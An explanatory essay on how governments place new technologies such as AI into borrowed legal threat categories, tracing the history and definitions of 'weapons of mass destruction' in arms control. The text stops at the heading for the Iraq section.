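# Borrowed threat categories and the governance of new technologies: from weapons of mass destruction to AI

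## What a threat category is and how a new technology is put into one

Governments often deal with a new danger by placing it in a legal category written for an older one. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign person use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department relied on export law, which covers goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country. It had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown.

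A *threat category* is a class of dangers, or of things exposed to danger, to which a law or policy attaches special powers and duties. Examples include "weapon of mass destruction"; "critical infrastructure", meaning systems whose loss would seriously harm a country; and "supply-chain risk", which in US procurement law covers the danger that someone will sabotage government systems through a supplier's product. A government *borrows* a category when it places a new technology in that category. Since the 1940s, governments have borrowed categories, or considered doing so, for radiological weapons, computer attacks, encryption software, the opioid fentanyl and AI. Defenders say borrowing gives a government *leverage*, meaning authority, money, attention or speed it would otherwise lack. Critics say it causes *distortion*, in which the government covers the wrong things, applies the wrong remedy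 or neglects other dangers.

### Trigger and remedy

Every threat category links a *trigger*, the condition a thing must meet to fall in the category, to a *remedy*, which is what the category allows or requires the government to do. The government may prosecute, license, exclude, protect, ban or retaliate. This link matters because the drafters chose the remedy with the older danger in mind. A licence works well where an exporter knows the customer and can hold the shipment until the government decides. Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

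Triggers also differ in how much they leave to the official's judgment. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, contrasts two instructions to a police officer. An officer enforcing a limit of fifty-five miles an hour only has to find out a driver's speed, while one told to "ensure safe driving" must decide what safe driving is. Many security laws resemble the second instruction because they let an official act on an "unacceptable risk".

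An invented example shows the three main kinds of trigger. Suppose a firework has hurt several people in a crowded market square, and the town council wants a rule. It could forbid rockets, which is a *type test* because it depends on what kind of object someone brings. It could forbid anything able to injure more than ten people at once, which is an *effect test*. Or it could forbid anything a person brings in order to terrify the crowd, which is a *motive test*, under which the object itself hardly matters.

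The tests classify the same objects differently. A child's foam rocket meets the type test, though it could hurt nobody. A gas cylinder under a food stall doesn't meet the type test but does meet the effect test, even if the cook intends no harm. A suitcase of old newspapers, left in public by a man who hopes people will mistake it for a bomb, meets only the motive test.

Suppose the drone has just been invented. The type test does not cover it unless an official is willing to classify it as a listed type, such as a rocket. The effect test can cover it with no change of wording, but only after someone has estimated how many people a drone could injure, and for a new machine that estimate is partly a guess. The motive test covers the drone, as it would any object, because it does not depend on the object. But it is little help beforehand, because officials cannot see a person's intention.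 Motive tests are therefore suited to prosecution, and type tests to licences and bans, where an official has to know in advance what to stop.

Real categories combine tests of type and effect. The United Nations' 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction lists types of weapon, then adds any later weapon of comparable effect. An effect test can also identify things to protect. For example, a town council might guard any bridge or pump the town could not do without.

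### Four routes into a category

According to *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021), when a technology outpaces the law, legal actors can extend existing law, make new law, or rethink the whole regime. Borrowing a threat category is a form of extension. It happens by four routes, which differ most in who has a chance to object.

A legislature can amend the statute. Opponents can contest the amendment in committee, in the press and at the ballot box before it takes effect, and once it passes, a court will usually set it aside only on constitutional grounds. But this process is slow. In June 2026 the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote use of controlled items within export law, was pending in Congress, and the Commerce Department acted without waiting for it.

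Executive designation is faster, because a statute has already given an official the power to name particular things or companies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains, for instance, that export law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence, for example where the activity may help somebody develop weapons of mass destruction. The named party can sue afterwards, and sometimes its customers can too. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the June order. But a challenger may have to argue against unpublished reasons. The department issued that order without review by other agencies, as S&P Global (2026) reported, and ended it on 30 June, sooner than most lawsuits are decided.

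Officials, prosecutors and judges can also borrow a category by interpreting an existing word broadly enough to cover the new thing. In 1931 the US Supreme Court rejected one such reading, holding that an aeroplane was not a "vehicle" under a federal law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines, and threw out the conviction. Congress added aircraft to the statute in 1945. A defendant or a regulated company can challenge a broad reading in court, and has a good chance of winning if the word does not plausibly cover the new thing. If nobody challenges the reading, it stands. The June order rested partly on such a reading. The department treated remote use of a model as an "export", although Mayer Brown points out that the department had given the opposite advice about remote software three times between 2009 and 2014.

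Anyone can argue by analogy. A minister, a general or a newspaper columnist might say that a new technology is like an old danger. The analogy has no legal effect, so opponents cannot appeal against it and can only reply in the same debate. If it wins the debate, it may then become the reason for an amendment, a designation or a bold reading of existing law.

### Rules that cover too much or too little

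No trigger fits its purpose perfectly. Schauer describes a rule as a generalization that officials follow even where it does not serve its purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen, meant to keep irresponsible people off the road, is *over-inclusive* because it bars some careful fifteen-year-olds and *under-inclusive* because it admits reckless adults. New technology makes the mismatch worse. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, lists over- and under-inclusion as one of four legal problems that technical change brings, along with uncertainty about how old rules apply, the need for special new rules, and obsolete rules.

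The best-known example in this literature is a rule against vehicles in the park, which the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used in 1958. Hart held that such a rule has a core of clear cases, such as an ordinary car, and a penumbra of uncertain ones, where a judge has to decide what the law ought to be. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied with the example of a military truck, in working order, that some patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial. Fuller argued that nobody could tell whether the rule applied to the truck without knowing the rule's purpose. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks that Hart almost certainly took his example from the aeroplane case, and sides with him on language. The truck is a puzzle only because it is a vehicle, and a bed of poppies planted as a memorial would raise no question under the rule. A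 rule's wording can therefore cover a case that falls outside its purpose, as with the truck, or fail to cover one that falls within it. Complaints about new weapons are usually of the second kind, that a weapon does just the harm the drafters feared but isn't covered by their wording.

A rule can be repaired by narrowing or widening it, and Schauer observes that widening looks like a larger claim of power. If a restaurant sign reads "No dogs allowed", a waiter who admits a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule because it is over-inclusive, while a waiter who turns away bears and pigs widens it because it is under-inclusive. Borrowing a threat category nearly always widens it. Schauer cautions, however, that this ranking assumes officials do more harm by wrongly using power than by wrongly failing to use it. Someone who fears the new weapon more than the overzealous official may reverse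 the ranking. Much of the dispute over borrowing depends on which of these harms people think is worse.

The other issue is who may revise a rule and who may only apply it. An officer may conclude, even correctly, that bugging a dangerous man without a court order would do good, and still have no authority to add an exception to the law. Schauer defends this limit as a way to reduce mistakes as well as on grounds of authority. If officials who follow the rule make six mistakes in a thousand cases and officials who use their own judgement make ten, the rule is better, even though some of the six will look absurd. Schauer does not claim that following the rule always produces fewer mistakes, since that depends on the officials, the country and the period.

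### Calling something a security threat

Rules of any kind can fit their subject badly, including parking regulations and arms control. Threat categories differ from other categories in their use of the word "security". The usual account of that word is *securitization theory*, developed by international relations scholars known as the Copenhagen School. Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* treats "security" as a speech act, an utterance that does something, like a promise or a bet. When a representative of the state calls a development a security problem, they claim a special right to use whatever means are needed to block it. Wæver warns that those in power can always try to use this move to gain control of an issue.

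Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea of securitization in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they kept survival central to the concept but held that people can construct an issue as a matter of life and death in any of five sectors: military, environmental, economic, societal or political. A speaker presents something as a threat to the existence of a state or a people and asks an audience to accept measures outside normal politics. Securitization occurs only if the audience accepts.

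The theory's weak point is that it is hard to tell whether an audience has accepted a claim that something is a threat, and Wæver has conceded that the term "audience" needs a better definition. The review article *'Securitization' revisited* distinguishes between an audience's moral support and its formal mandate. In 2003 Tony Blair lacked the British public's support for invading Iraq, but Parliament's vote gave him the formal mandate he needed.

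In these terms, a threat category is a mandate that a legislature gave in advance. Borrowing the category lets an official use the assent an audience once gave for an old danger to act on a new one. The official would need fresh assent to amend a statute, but not to send a private letter. The theory cannot show that the official is exaggerating, because it sets aside whether the danger is real. Many remedies are also routine, such as the export licences that clerks process every working day, which fits the view of scholars who reject a sharp line between normal and exceptional politics. These doubts do not undermine Wæver's more modest point that talk of security brings with it a picture of threat and defence, with the state in the leading role, and that this is "not always an improvement".

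### Why an analogy is less than a placement

Comparisons with past dangers influence governments even when nobody drafts a legal document. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, studied the American decisions of 1965 on Vietnam and concluded that leaders reason with historical analogies and do not only use them to justify choices they have already made. Leaders use analogies to define the situation, judge the stakes, find a course of action, estimate its chances, weigh its morality and see its dangers. In 1965 they saw the Korean War as a case for gradual escalation and the Munich agreement of 1938 as evidence that concessions invite aggression. They gave too little weight to the warning from the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Khong argues that policymakers tend to choose analogies by surface likeness and then keep them despite contrary evidence.

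An analogy still binds people less than a legal category does. People can use several analogies at once, as they did in 1965, and a leader can take one lesson from Korea, ignore the rest, and drop the comparison a month later. Once something meets the criteria for a legal category, the remedies attached to that category become available even if no one still finds the comparison apt, and officials who never heard the original argument have to work with the category.

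Putting a technology into a legal category also requires a closer likeness than drawing an analogy does, because a poor fit subjects people to the wrong law. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and found that, even without a close resemblance, the comparison gives writers concepts, warnings and a licence to discuss radical proposals. An analogy can even be useful where it fails, because the failure teaches something about the new case.

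### The case for leverage and the case for distortion

The best argument for borrowing an existing category is that it saves time. A legislature may take years to agree on a statute, while a danger may cause harm within weeks. An old category comes with inspectors, a budget, courts familiar with its terms and often allies who keep similar lists, none of which a new law can create overnight. Some drafters also meant their categories to cover weapons they could not foresee. Legislators who write a new law in their first fright over a technology may fix early misunderstandings in place for decades. On this view, a rough fit now is better than an exact fit that arrives after the harm, and officials can later exempt what the category should not cover.

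The argument from distortion is that a borrowed category can be an unsuitable remedy even for a real and urgent danger. Older categories carry assumptions about their subject, perhaps that it is a physical object with few makers or that it has to cross a border. Where these assumptions are false, the government restricts harmless people and misses dangerous ones. Because the government has visibly acted, the pressure for a better law fades. Power also passes to the office that holds the category, whatever its staff know about the technology. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes a similar effect in AI policy, where treating AI as a tool, as infrastructure or as an intermediary draws attention to some legal questions and away from others. Someone can support a government power and still object to exercising it through a borrowed category. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive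 to suspend access* (2026), though a protest by the company under restriction, endorsed a government power to block unsafe releases and asked that it rest on a "statutory process".

Both claims can be true, since a government can act faster and still aim its measures badly. Four questions determine which claim better describes a particular case.

1. Does the trigger fit? The test is which dangerous things the condition misses and which harmless ones it catches, on the wording that the drafters chose.
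2. Does the remedy fit? Even where the trigger fits perfectly, the licence, ban or prosecution may do nothing about this kind of harm.
3. Who gains authority? This takes in which office may now act, who could have refused it beforehand and who can contest it afterwards.
4. What loses attention? Inspectors and money that go to the new entry come from somewhere, often from a duller danger that was in the category already.

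Suppose the council in the market town calls the drone a rocket, though the word fits badly. Confiscation at the gate fails because drones don't come in that way. The constable gains a new power over the model-aircraft club, while a possible hazard, the gas cylinder under the onion stall, still hasn't been checked.

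## Weapons of mass destruction in arms control

The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" is older than the atomic bomb. In December 1937 the Archbishop of Canterbury, Cosmo Gordon Lang, spoke of the horror of another general war fought with "all the new weapons of mass destruction". German aircraft had bombed the Basque town of Guernica that spring, and Japanese aircraft were bombing Chinese cities. According to the etymological entry *weapon of mass destruction / WMD / conventional weapon* (2025), which records no earlier use, Lang had these raids in mind, so the phrase first referred to the bombing of civilians with conventional weapons.

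Diplomats took up similar words three months after Hiroshima. On 15 November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy to work out how to eliminate atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction". Martin (2012), in *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, reports that Vannevar Bush, the head of America's wartime science effort, claimed to have written the phrase and meant it to cover biological weapons too. The UN General Assembly repeated the wording in its first resolution, on 24 January 1946. A resolution of 14 December referred to weapons adaptable "now or in the future" to mass destruction, which included weapons not yet invented.

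None of these texts listed the "other" weapons, which became a practical problem in 1947. That year the Security Council set up a second body, the Commission for Conventional Armaments, to work on armies and ordinary weapons, and excluded matters that belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission. This sense of "conventional" was new. *weapon of mass destruction / WMD / conventional weapon* traces it to American newspapers of 1945 and 1946, which used the word for weapons other than the atomic bomb. To know the limits of its own work, the new commission had to know which weapons the Atomic Energy Commission covered. It adopted a definition in August 1948, after about a year of discussion.

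At first, placing a weapon in the category meant only that the Commission for Conventional Armaments would not discuss it. No state gave up a weapon or promised to. The Commission was dividing work between two committees, both of which the UN replaced in 1952, and had no reason to consider whether its wording would suit a ban, a criminal charge or a case for war.

### The 1948 definition

The definition names atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. It also covers "any weapons developed in the future" with characteristics "comparable in destructive effect" to those of the atomic bomb or the other listed weapons.

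Under the type test, the scale of destruction is irrelevant. A small nuclear artillery shell is a weapon of mass destruction even if it is fired into an empty desert, and so is a single nerve-agent grenade. Firebombs are not, however many people they kill. *Farewell to WMD* (Enemark, 2011) gives an estimate of 100,000 dead from one night of firebombing in Tokyo in March 1945, and a figure of 68,000 for the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The clause on future weapons could not cover firebombs either, because they already existed. The category that now bore Lang's phrase therefore excluded the kind of bombing that had horrified him. The Commission could hardly have decided otherwise, since its subject was conventional armaments and excluding ordinary bombs would have left it little to discuss.

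The future clause is harder to apply. "Destructive effect" might mean deaths, ruined buildings or unusable land, and the Commission set no figure for any of them. The word "or" also makes the threshold uncertain, because it could mean that a new weapon need only match the weakest on the list. The religious cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and on a literal reading a new weapon of about that power would qualify. Someone who gives more weight to the words "mass destruction" would expect a new weapon to come much closer to destroying a city. The Commission named nobody to choose between these readings or to announce that a weapon had met the test.

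### Treaties that use the phrase without defining it

Two treaties put the phrase into binding law. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars its parties from placing objects carrying "nuclear weapons or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" in orbit, installing such weapons on the Moon, or stationing them elsewhere in space. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 similarly bars its parties from placing them on the ocean floor beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone. Neither treaty defines the phrase. Both limit where a state may put these weapons but let it keep its whole arsenal elsewhere.

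The gap hardly mattered to governments in 1967, because the weapons they were arguing about were nuclear. That year the Soviet Union was testing a system to launch a warhead and bring it down before it had completed an orbit of the Earth. The US Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, said that this would not breach the treaty, because the warhead would never make a full circuit. The argument was about the meaning of "orbit", and nobody had to ask whether a nuclear warhead was a weapon of mass destruction.

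A heavy metal rod dropped from a satellite to hit the ground at enormous speed would be a harder case. It contains nothing on the 1948 list, and whether its effect is comparable depends on its size and on calculations that rival governments would dispute. A 1985 master's thesis, which *weapon of mass destruction / WMD / conventional weapon* quotes as the earliest known use of the abbreviation "WMD", argued that Article IV depends on the destruction a weapon causes, not on whether it is conventional. The thesis would have counted even killing by flooding large areas or destroying crops. On that view the rod could be illegal in orbit, but it would be allowed if only the listed types counted. The treaty does not give any court or agency the job of deciding.

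Governments still invoke Article IV, and they still do so mainly over nuclear weapons. In early 2024, American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, and in April Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on the subject. On 8 November, the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and security, approved a text called "Weapons of mass destruction in outer space" by 159 votes to 5, with 6 abstentions (United Nations, 2024).

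The Security Council has taken much stronger measures against weapons of mass destruction. In January 1992 its members declared the spread of all such weapons a threat to international peace and security. The UN Charter lets the Council issue binding orders when it finds such a threat, and the Council used this power in resolution 1540 of April 2004, shortly after the exposure of a network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology. The resolution requires every state to refuse help to private groups that seek these weapons, pass and enforce laws against such groups, and control its borders, exports and stocks of sensitive material. It binds even states that never joined the treaties on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

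The Security Council imposed on some 190 countries a duty to legislate that treaty negotiators would have needed years to agree. The open-ended phrase "all weapons of mass destruction" appears in the preamble, where the Council explains its reasons, but the binding paragraphs refer to "nuclear, chemical or biological weapons". These paragraphs omit radiological weapons and have no clause for future weapons. The vague term was enough to justify the Council's authority, but legislators and customs officers needed a list to carry out the order.

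### More than forty definitions

National governments did not settle on the 1948 wording either. In January 2005 the US Secretary of Defense, Donald Rumsfeld, put the military's Strategic Command in charge of coordinating the department's work against weapons of mass destruction, so the command's responsibilities depended on what the term meant. Carus (2012), in *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"*, found more than 40 definitions with some official or semi-official standing. The Defense Department had adopted several that were inconsistent with one another, and some differed from the White House's.

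Carus reduced most of the definitions of weapons of mass destruction to five basic ones, which Enemark sets out. The table applies these five to four attacks. A "dirty bomb" is an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material.

| Basic definition | Sarin in a subway | Dirty bomb | Large truck bomb | Computer attack that blacks out a country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Yes | No | No | No |
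| The same, plus radiological weapons (CBRN) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| CBRN plus high explosives | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CBRN, high explosives and other means of massive disruption | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any weapon that causes massive destruction or kills large numbers | Depends on the harm | Depends on the harm | Depends on the harm | Depends on the harm |

Much of this variety comes from offices having different jobs. The CBRN list makes sense for a soldier who supplies protective suits and so needs to know about contamination. A police force that responds to bombings has good reason to include explosives, as some American criminal statutes do. Problems arise when money or authority passes from one office to another under the same phrase. The White House may tell a general to combat one set of weapons while the department's manual describes another. The problem for arms control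 is simpler, because a state can sincerely promise to oppose weapons of mass destruction and mean something narrower than its neighbour does.

### Radiological weapons

Radiological weapons were on the 1948 list, so nobody has had to show that they are destructive enough to belong there. They were included because military planners in the first atomic years thought an army might spread intensely radioactive reactor waste to kill troops or make ground impassable. The US Army tested radiological munitions in Utah between 1949 and 1952, and Iraq tested a radiological bomb in 1987, but both abandoned the work. No army has used such a weapon in war. The material endangers the people who handle it and decays in storage, and other weapons kill faster.

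A 1987 accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia gives some idea of the harm a dirty bomb could do. Scavengers took a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic, broke open its capsule of caesium, a radioactive metal, and shared the glowing powder with family and friends. Four people died. The authorities checked more than 110,000 people for contamination, demolished houses and removed thousands of cubic metres of waste. A dirty bomb in a business district might likewise kill few people through radiation but frighten many and close streets for months. If someone invented the dirty bomb today, it could count as a weapon of mass destruction only under the clause on future weapons, and it would probably not qualify unless officials counted the loss of usable land as destruction.

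Listing radiological weapons as weapons of mass destruction did not lead to a ban. In July 1979, after two years of bilateral talks, the United States and the Soviet Union presented a joint draft treaty to the Committee on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva that became the Conference on Disarmament in 1984. The treaty would have banned devices designed to spread radioactive material and cause harm through its radiation, but not nuclear explosives. Because the two superpowers seldom agreed in this period, their joint support made the draft look likely to succeed.

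Other delegations thought the draft treaty on radiological weapons missed the real danger. Sweden pointed out that no army seemed to want purpose-made radiological weapons, whereas an ordinary bomb dropped on a nuclear power station could contaminate a region. It proposed that the same treaty forbid such attacks. The question became urgent in 1981, when Israel bombed a reactor under construction in Iraq. The United States and several allies answered that attacks on power stations were a matter for the laws of war. Some non-aligned states also disliked the exclusion of nuclear explosives, because they thought the text might seem to accept those weapons. The negotiating body worked by consensus, and the draft never became a treaty.

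States made more progress when they dropped the military category and dealt with crime instead. The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, which the General Assembly adopted in 2005, requires its parties to prosecute anyone who uses radioactive material to kill, to injure, or to do substantial damage to property or the environment. It explicitly covers contamination, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that anything comparable to an atomic bomb was used. The convention does not govern the activities of armed forces, which the 1979 draft was meant to restrain.

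In 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on "Prohibiting the use of radiological weapons", by 164 votes to 4 with 13 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the four opponents were North Korea, Iran, Syria and Russia, although the Soviet Union had co-written the 1979 draft. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, so radiological weapons still have no binding prohibition of their own, although the definition has included them for three-quarters of a century.

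### Chemical and biological weapons

Chemical weapons are strongly prohibited, but the prohibition owes little to the category of "weapons of mass destruction". After the gas attacks of the First World War, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade the use in war of poisonous gases and bacteriological methods, twelve years before Lang used the phrase in his address. People objected to the way gas killed and maimed, which a measure of destructive effect does not capture. Enemark attributes under one per cent of the war's battle deaths to gas, and says that two or three per cent of the soldiers gassed on the Western Front died.

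The 1925 Geneva Protocol covered the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their manufacture, and many states reserved the right to reply in kind. When governments tried to close these gaps in the 1960s, the Soviet Union and its allies wanted one treaty for both kinds of weapon. In 1968 Britain proposed to take biological weapons first. Armies relied on them less than on chemical weapons and expected to give them up more easily, while a chemical treaty would need inspectors inside a large civilian industry. President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in 1969, and the Soviet Union agreed to separate treaties in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. Its parties promised to continue negotiating about chemical weapons, and a treaty on those took two more decades.

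The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 both mention weapons of mass destruction in their preambles, but each defines what it prohibits in terms specific to its subject. The Biological Weapons Convention covers microbes, other biological agents and toxins, of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any chemical whose action on living processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity suit that purpose. Lawyers call this the *general purpose criterion*, which combines a test of type with something close to a test of motive. For example, chlorine is legal at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon when an air force drops a cylinder of it on a town.

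This wording has two advantages over the 1948 definition. It doesn't require mass effect, so it covers a poisoning with a single victim. The United Nations' *First Committee Forwards Three Draft Resolutions on Weapons of Mass Destruction* reports that a resolution the committee approved in October 2023 condemned the poisoning of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny and the use of chemical weapons since 2012 in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and the United Kingdom. The Malaysian case was the murder of one man, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport. The drafters also left the definition open to new chemicals, so it covers them without amendment. Novichoks, a family of Soviet-designed nerve agents, were already illegal as weapons when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. Governments then added these agents to the convention's lists of chemicals that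 states must declare and inspectors check. Inspectors already knew how to look for new chemicals.

The chemical convention's remedies were specific too. Parties declare their stocks and factories, destroy them, and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the more than 70,000 tonnes that member states had declared. The system depends on honest declarations, and its record on these is mixed. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, but in September 2023 the organisation still judged the Syrian declaration neither accurate nor complete. That autumn's resolution passed the committee by 154 votes to 7, with Russia, China and Syria among those against.

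The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a weaker treaty because it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of its three depositary governments, ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military site killed around 70 people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. A separate treaty therefore does not guarantee compliance, though it lets negotiators see what is still missing. In 2022 the convention's review conference set up a working group to propose ways to strengthen the treaty, possibly including legally binding measures.

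The broad label arguably helped to keep chemical and biological weapons on the same agenda as nuclear ones for decades, and the preambles present both treaties as steps towards wider disarmament. It is hard to know how much the label contributed, because the taboo on poison gas is older than the label, and radiological weapons had the same label but did not gain a treaty.

### The clause for future weapons

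In 1975 the Soviet Union tried to turn the clause on future weapons into law by proposing a treaty that would ban all new types of weapons of mass destruction before anyone built them. It later gave examples, such as particle beams, infrasound and electromagnetic radiation that could injure people at a distance. Acting early was sensible because armed forces give up a weapon more readily before they have units, budgets and doctrine that depend on it.

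Western governments objected that nobody could define or inspect a weapon that did not exist. They argued that a treaty covering every future invention might also restrict peaceful physics and lead to disputes over whether a given laboratory was breaking it. They preferred to negotiate about each new weapon once someone had identified it. The General Assembly's first special session on disarmament, in 1978, largely took this view. Its final document called for efforts to prevent new types of weapons of mass destruction, allowed for specific agreements on types that might be identified, and asked for the question to stay under review. In 1977, the Assembly had reaffirmed the 1948 definition, including its clause on future weapons.

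The review became part of a standing item on the agenda of the Conference on Disarmament, which also covers radiological weapons. The Conference acts by consensus, so any of its 65 members can prevent it from identifying a new type of weapon of mass destruction. It has not concluded a treaty since the nuclear test ban talks of 1996, and in 2023, according to the United Nations, Mexico's representative complained that it had failed to fulfil its mandate for decades. Neither the Conference nor the Assembly has declared that a particular weapon meets the test of comparable destructive effect.

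Belarus keeps the item on the agenda with a resolution every three years that reaffirms the need to prevent new types of weapons of mass destruction. The resolution also asks the Conference to watch the matter and recommend negotiations on identified types when necessary. Soyuz.by's *UNGA adopts Belarus-initiated resolution to prohibit development of new types of weapons* (2020) described that year's text as preventive. In 2023 the full Assembly adopted the next one by 180 votes to 3 with one abstention, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2023* (2023). It won 16 more votes in favour than that session's resolution on radiological weapons, which already exist, perhaps because governments risk little by opposing weapons that nobody has named.

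In early November 2026 the First Committee approved the latest version of Belarus's resolution on preventing new types of weapons of mass destruction. Belarus's foreign ministry reported 177 votes in favour and 20 co-authors, including Russia, China, Kazakhstan and Pakistan (SB News, *UN adopted Belarus’ resolution on preventing development of new types of WMD*; Life.ru, *177 стран ООН поддержали резолюцию о запрете нового оружия массового уничтожения*, 2026). The committee's vote is a recommendation to the full Assembly, so the SB News headline is inaccurate. The ministry presented the result as proof of wide demand for the initiative. The vote shows that few governments object to the principle, but they have supported it by similar margins before without asking the Conference on Disarmament to examine any specific weapon.

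When states have wanted rules for a new weapon, they have usually negotiated about that weapon directly. In 1995 they agreed on a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, before such lasers were in general military use. On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems, which critics call killer robots. They did not have to decide whether these weapons are as destructive as atomic bombs to reach that agreement. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

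## One label for unlike weapons

Newspapers had almost stopped using the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" by the 1970s, but it came back. Maller, in *A Historical Look at the Genealogy of the WMD Category & Threat*, counted the articles containing it in the London *Times*: 167 in the 1950s, 19 in the 1970s, 508 in the 1990s, and 1,509 from 2001 to 2003. During the Cold War, the phrase mostly meant nuclear weapons. Maller dates the change in meaning to 1991. After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait that year, a single UN Security Council resolution, 687, banned Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Officials then began to speak of a single "WMD threat" from hostile states.

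Several specialists wanted to drop the phrase "weapons of mass destruction". The physicist Panofsky (1998) argued against it in *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'*. In 2005 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, removed it from its reference book on the spread of weapons. Cirincione (2005), who co-wrote the book, explained why in *The End of “WMD”*. Enemark made the fullest case in 2011.

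Critics of the label "weapons of mass destruction" argue that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons do very different amounts of harm. People can defend themselves against some of them but hardly at all against others, so each kind needs its own policy. A politician who uses one label for all three can offer evidence about one kind and win support for measures that only another would justify.

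### How unlike the weapons are

Panofsky estimates that nuclear explosives can multiply the explosive power of a military payload by up to a million. A one-megaton warhead over a large city would leave little standing or alive within five miles. Chemical weapons are many orders of magnitude less lethal than nuclear weapons, weight for weight. Enemark notes that armies in the First World War used more than a ton of gas for each person the gas killed.

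In 1993 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated the deaths that single attacks would cause in a city the size of Washington whose people had no protection. Enemark reproduces the figures.

| Weapon | Delivery | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Sarin, 300 kg | Missile | 60 to 200 |
| Sarin, 1,000 kg | Aircraft spraying along a line | 300 to 8,000 |
| Anthrax spores, 30 kg | Missile | 30,000 to 100,000 |
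| Anthrax spores, 100 kg | Aircraft spraying along a line | 130,000 to 3 million |
| Atomic bomb of about Hiroshima's size | Missile | 23,000 to 80,000 |
| One-megaton hydrogen bomb | Missile | 570,000 to 1.9 million |

On these figures, a missile carrying a hydrogen bomb kills about 9,500 times as many people as one carrying sarin. If weapons are grouped by destructive effect, chemical weapons clearly do not belong with nuclear ones. The case for separating biological weapons from nuclear ones is weaker, because a missile-load of anthrax kills slightly more people in these estimates than the smaller atomic bomb, and an aircraft spraying anthrax in ideal weather could kill more than the hydrogen bomb.

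Enemark rejects the anthrax figures. The office itself called its assumptions "somewhat arbitrary", and real attacks have done much less harm. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. In 1984, members of the Rajneesh cult put salmonella on salad bars in Oregon, which made 751 people ill and killed nobody. Sunlight, wind and rain can also ruin an attack. These are good reasons to think a biological catastrophe unlikely, but a few amateur attacks are weak evidence of what a competent state could do. Panofsky was more cautious. He allowed that germs might be as deadly as nuclear weapons of the same weight if an attacker could spread them widely enough, which a single explosion cannot do.

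Defences against these weapons differ as much as their effects. In the Second World War the British shot down about one in ten attacking aircraft, and Panofsky points out that a German unit flying ten raids at that rate would lose two-thirds of its strength. London survived, but the same rate of success would be useless against hydrogen bombs, since a single bomb that got through would destroy the city. Against gas, masks and protective clothing work fairly well, and Israel issued them to its civilians in 1991. Vaccines can stop a biological attack if doctors know which germ is coming, but an attacker may use a different one.

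A germ attack may also go unnoticed for days. Investigators took more than a year to connect the Oregon outbreak with the cult. Enemark therefore doubts the value of military units that train for all WMD at once. These units can detect gas and decontaminate its victims, but they cannot undo a nuclear explosion, and doctors and nurses would probably be the first to notice a biological attack.

Enemark makes a similar complaint about efforts to stop the weapons from spreading. Under the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States announced in 2003, governments intercept shipments of "WMD and related materials". This makes sense for plutonium, which is rare and hard to produce, but almost all the microbes that might serve as weapons occur in nature and in many laboratories. Much of what a weapon-maker needs is also knowledge, which customs officers cannot seize.

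In a 2004 paper that Enemark quotes, George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment warned that if "WMD" became the standard label, chemical and biological weapons would begin to gain the prestige, or "fear-respect-value", that only nuclear weapons had commanded. That year Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, offered to give up chemical and biological weapons if Israel gave up its nuclear arsenal. Enemark thinks the common label made this lopsided bargain sound reasonable. The label may have helped, but a government without nuclear weapons has every reason to propose such a trade, whatever the weapons are called.

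### Iraq, 2002 to 2003

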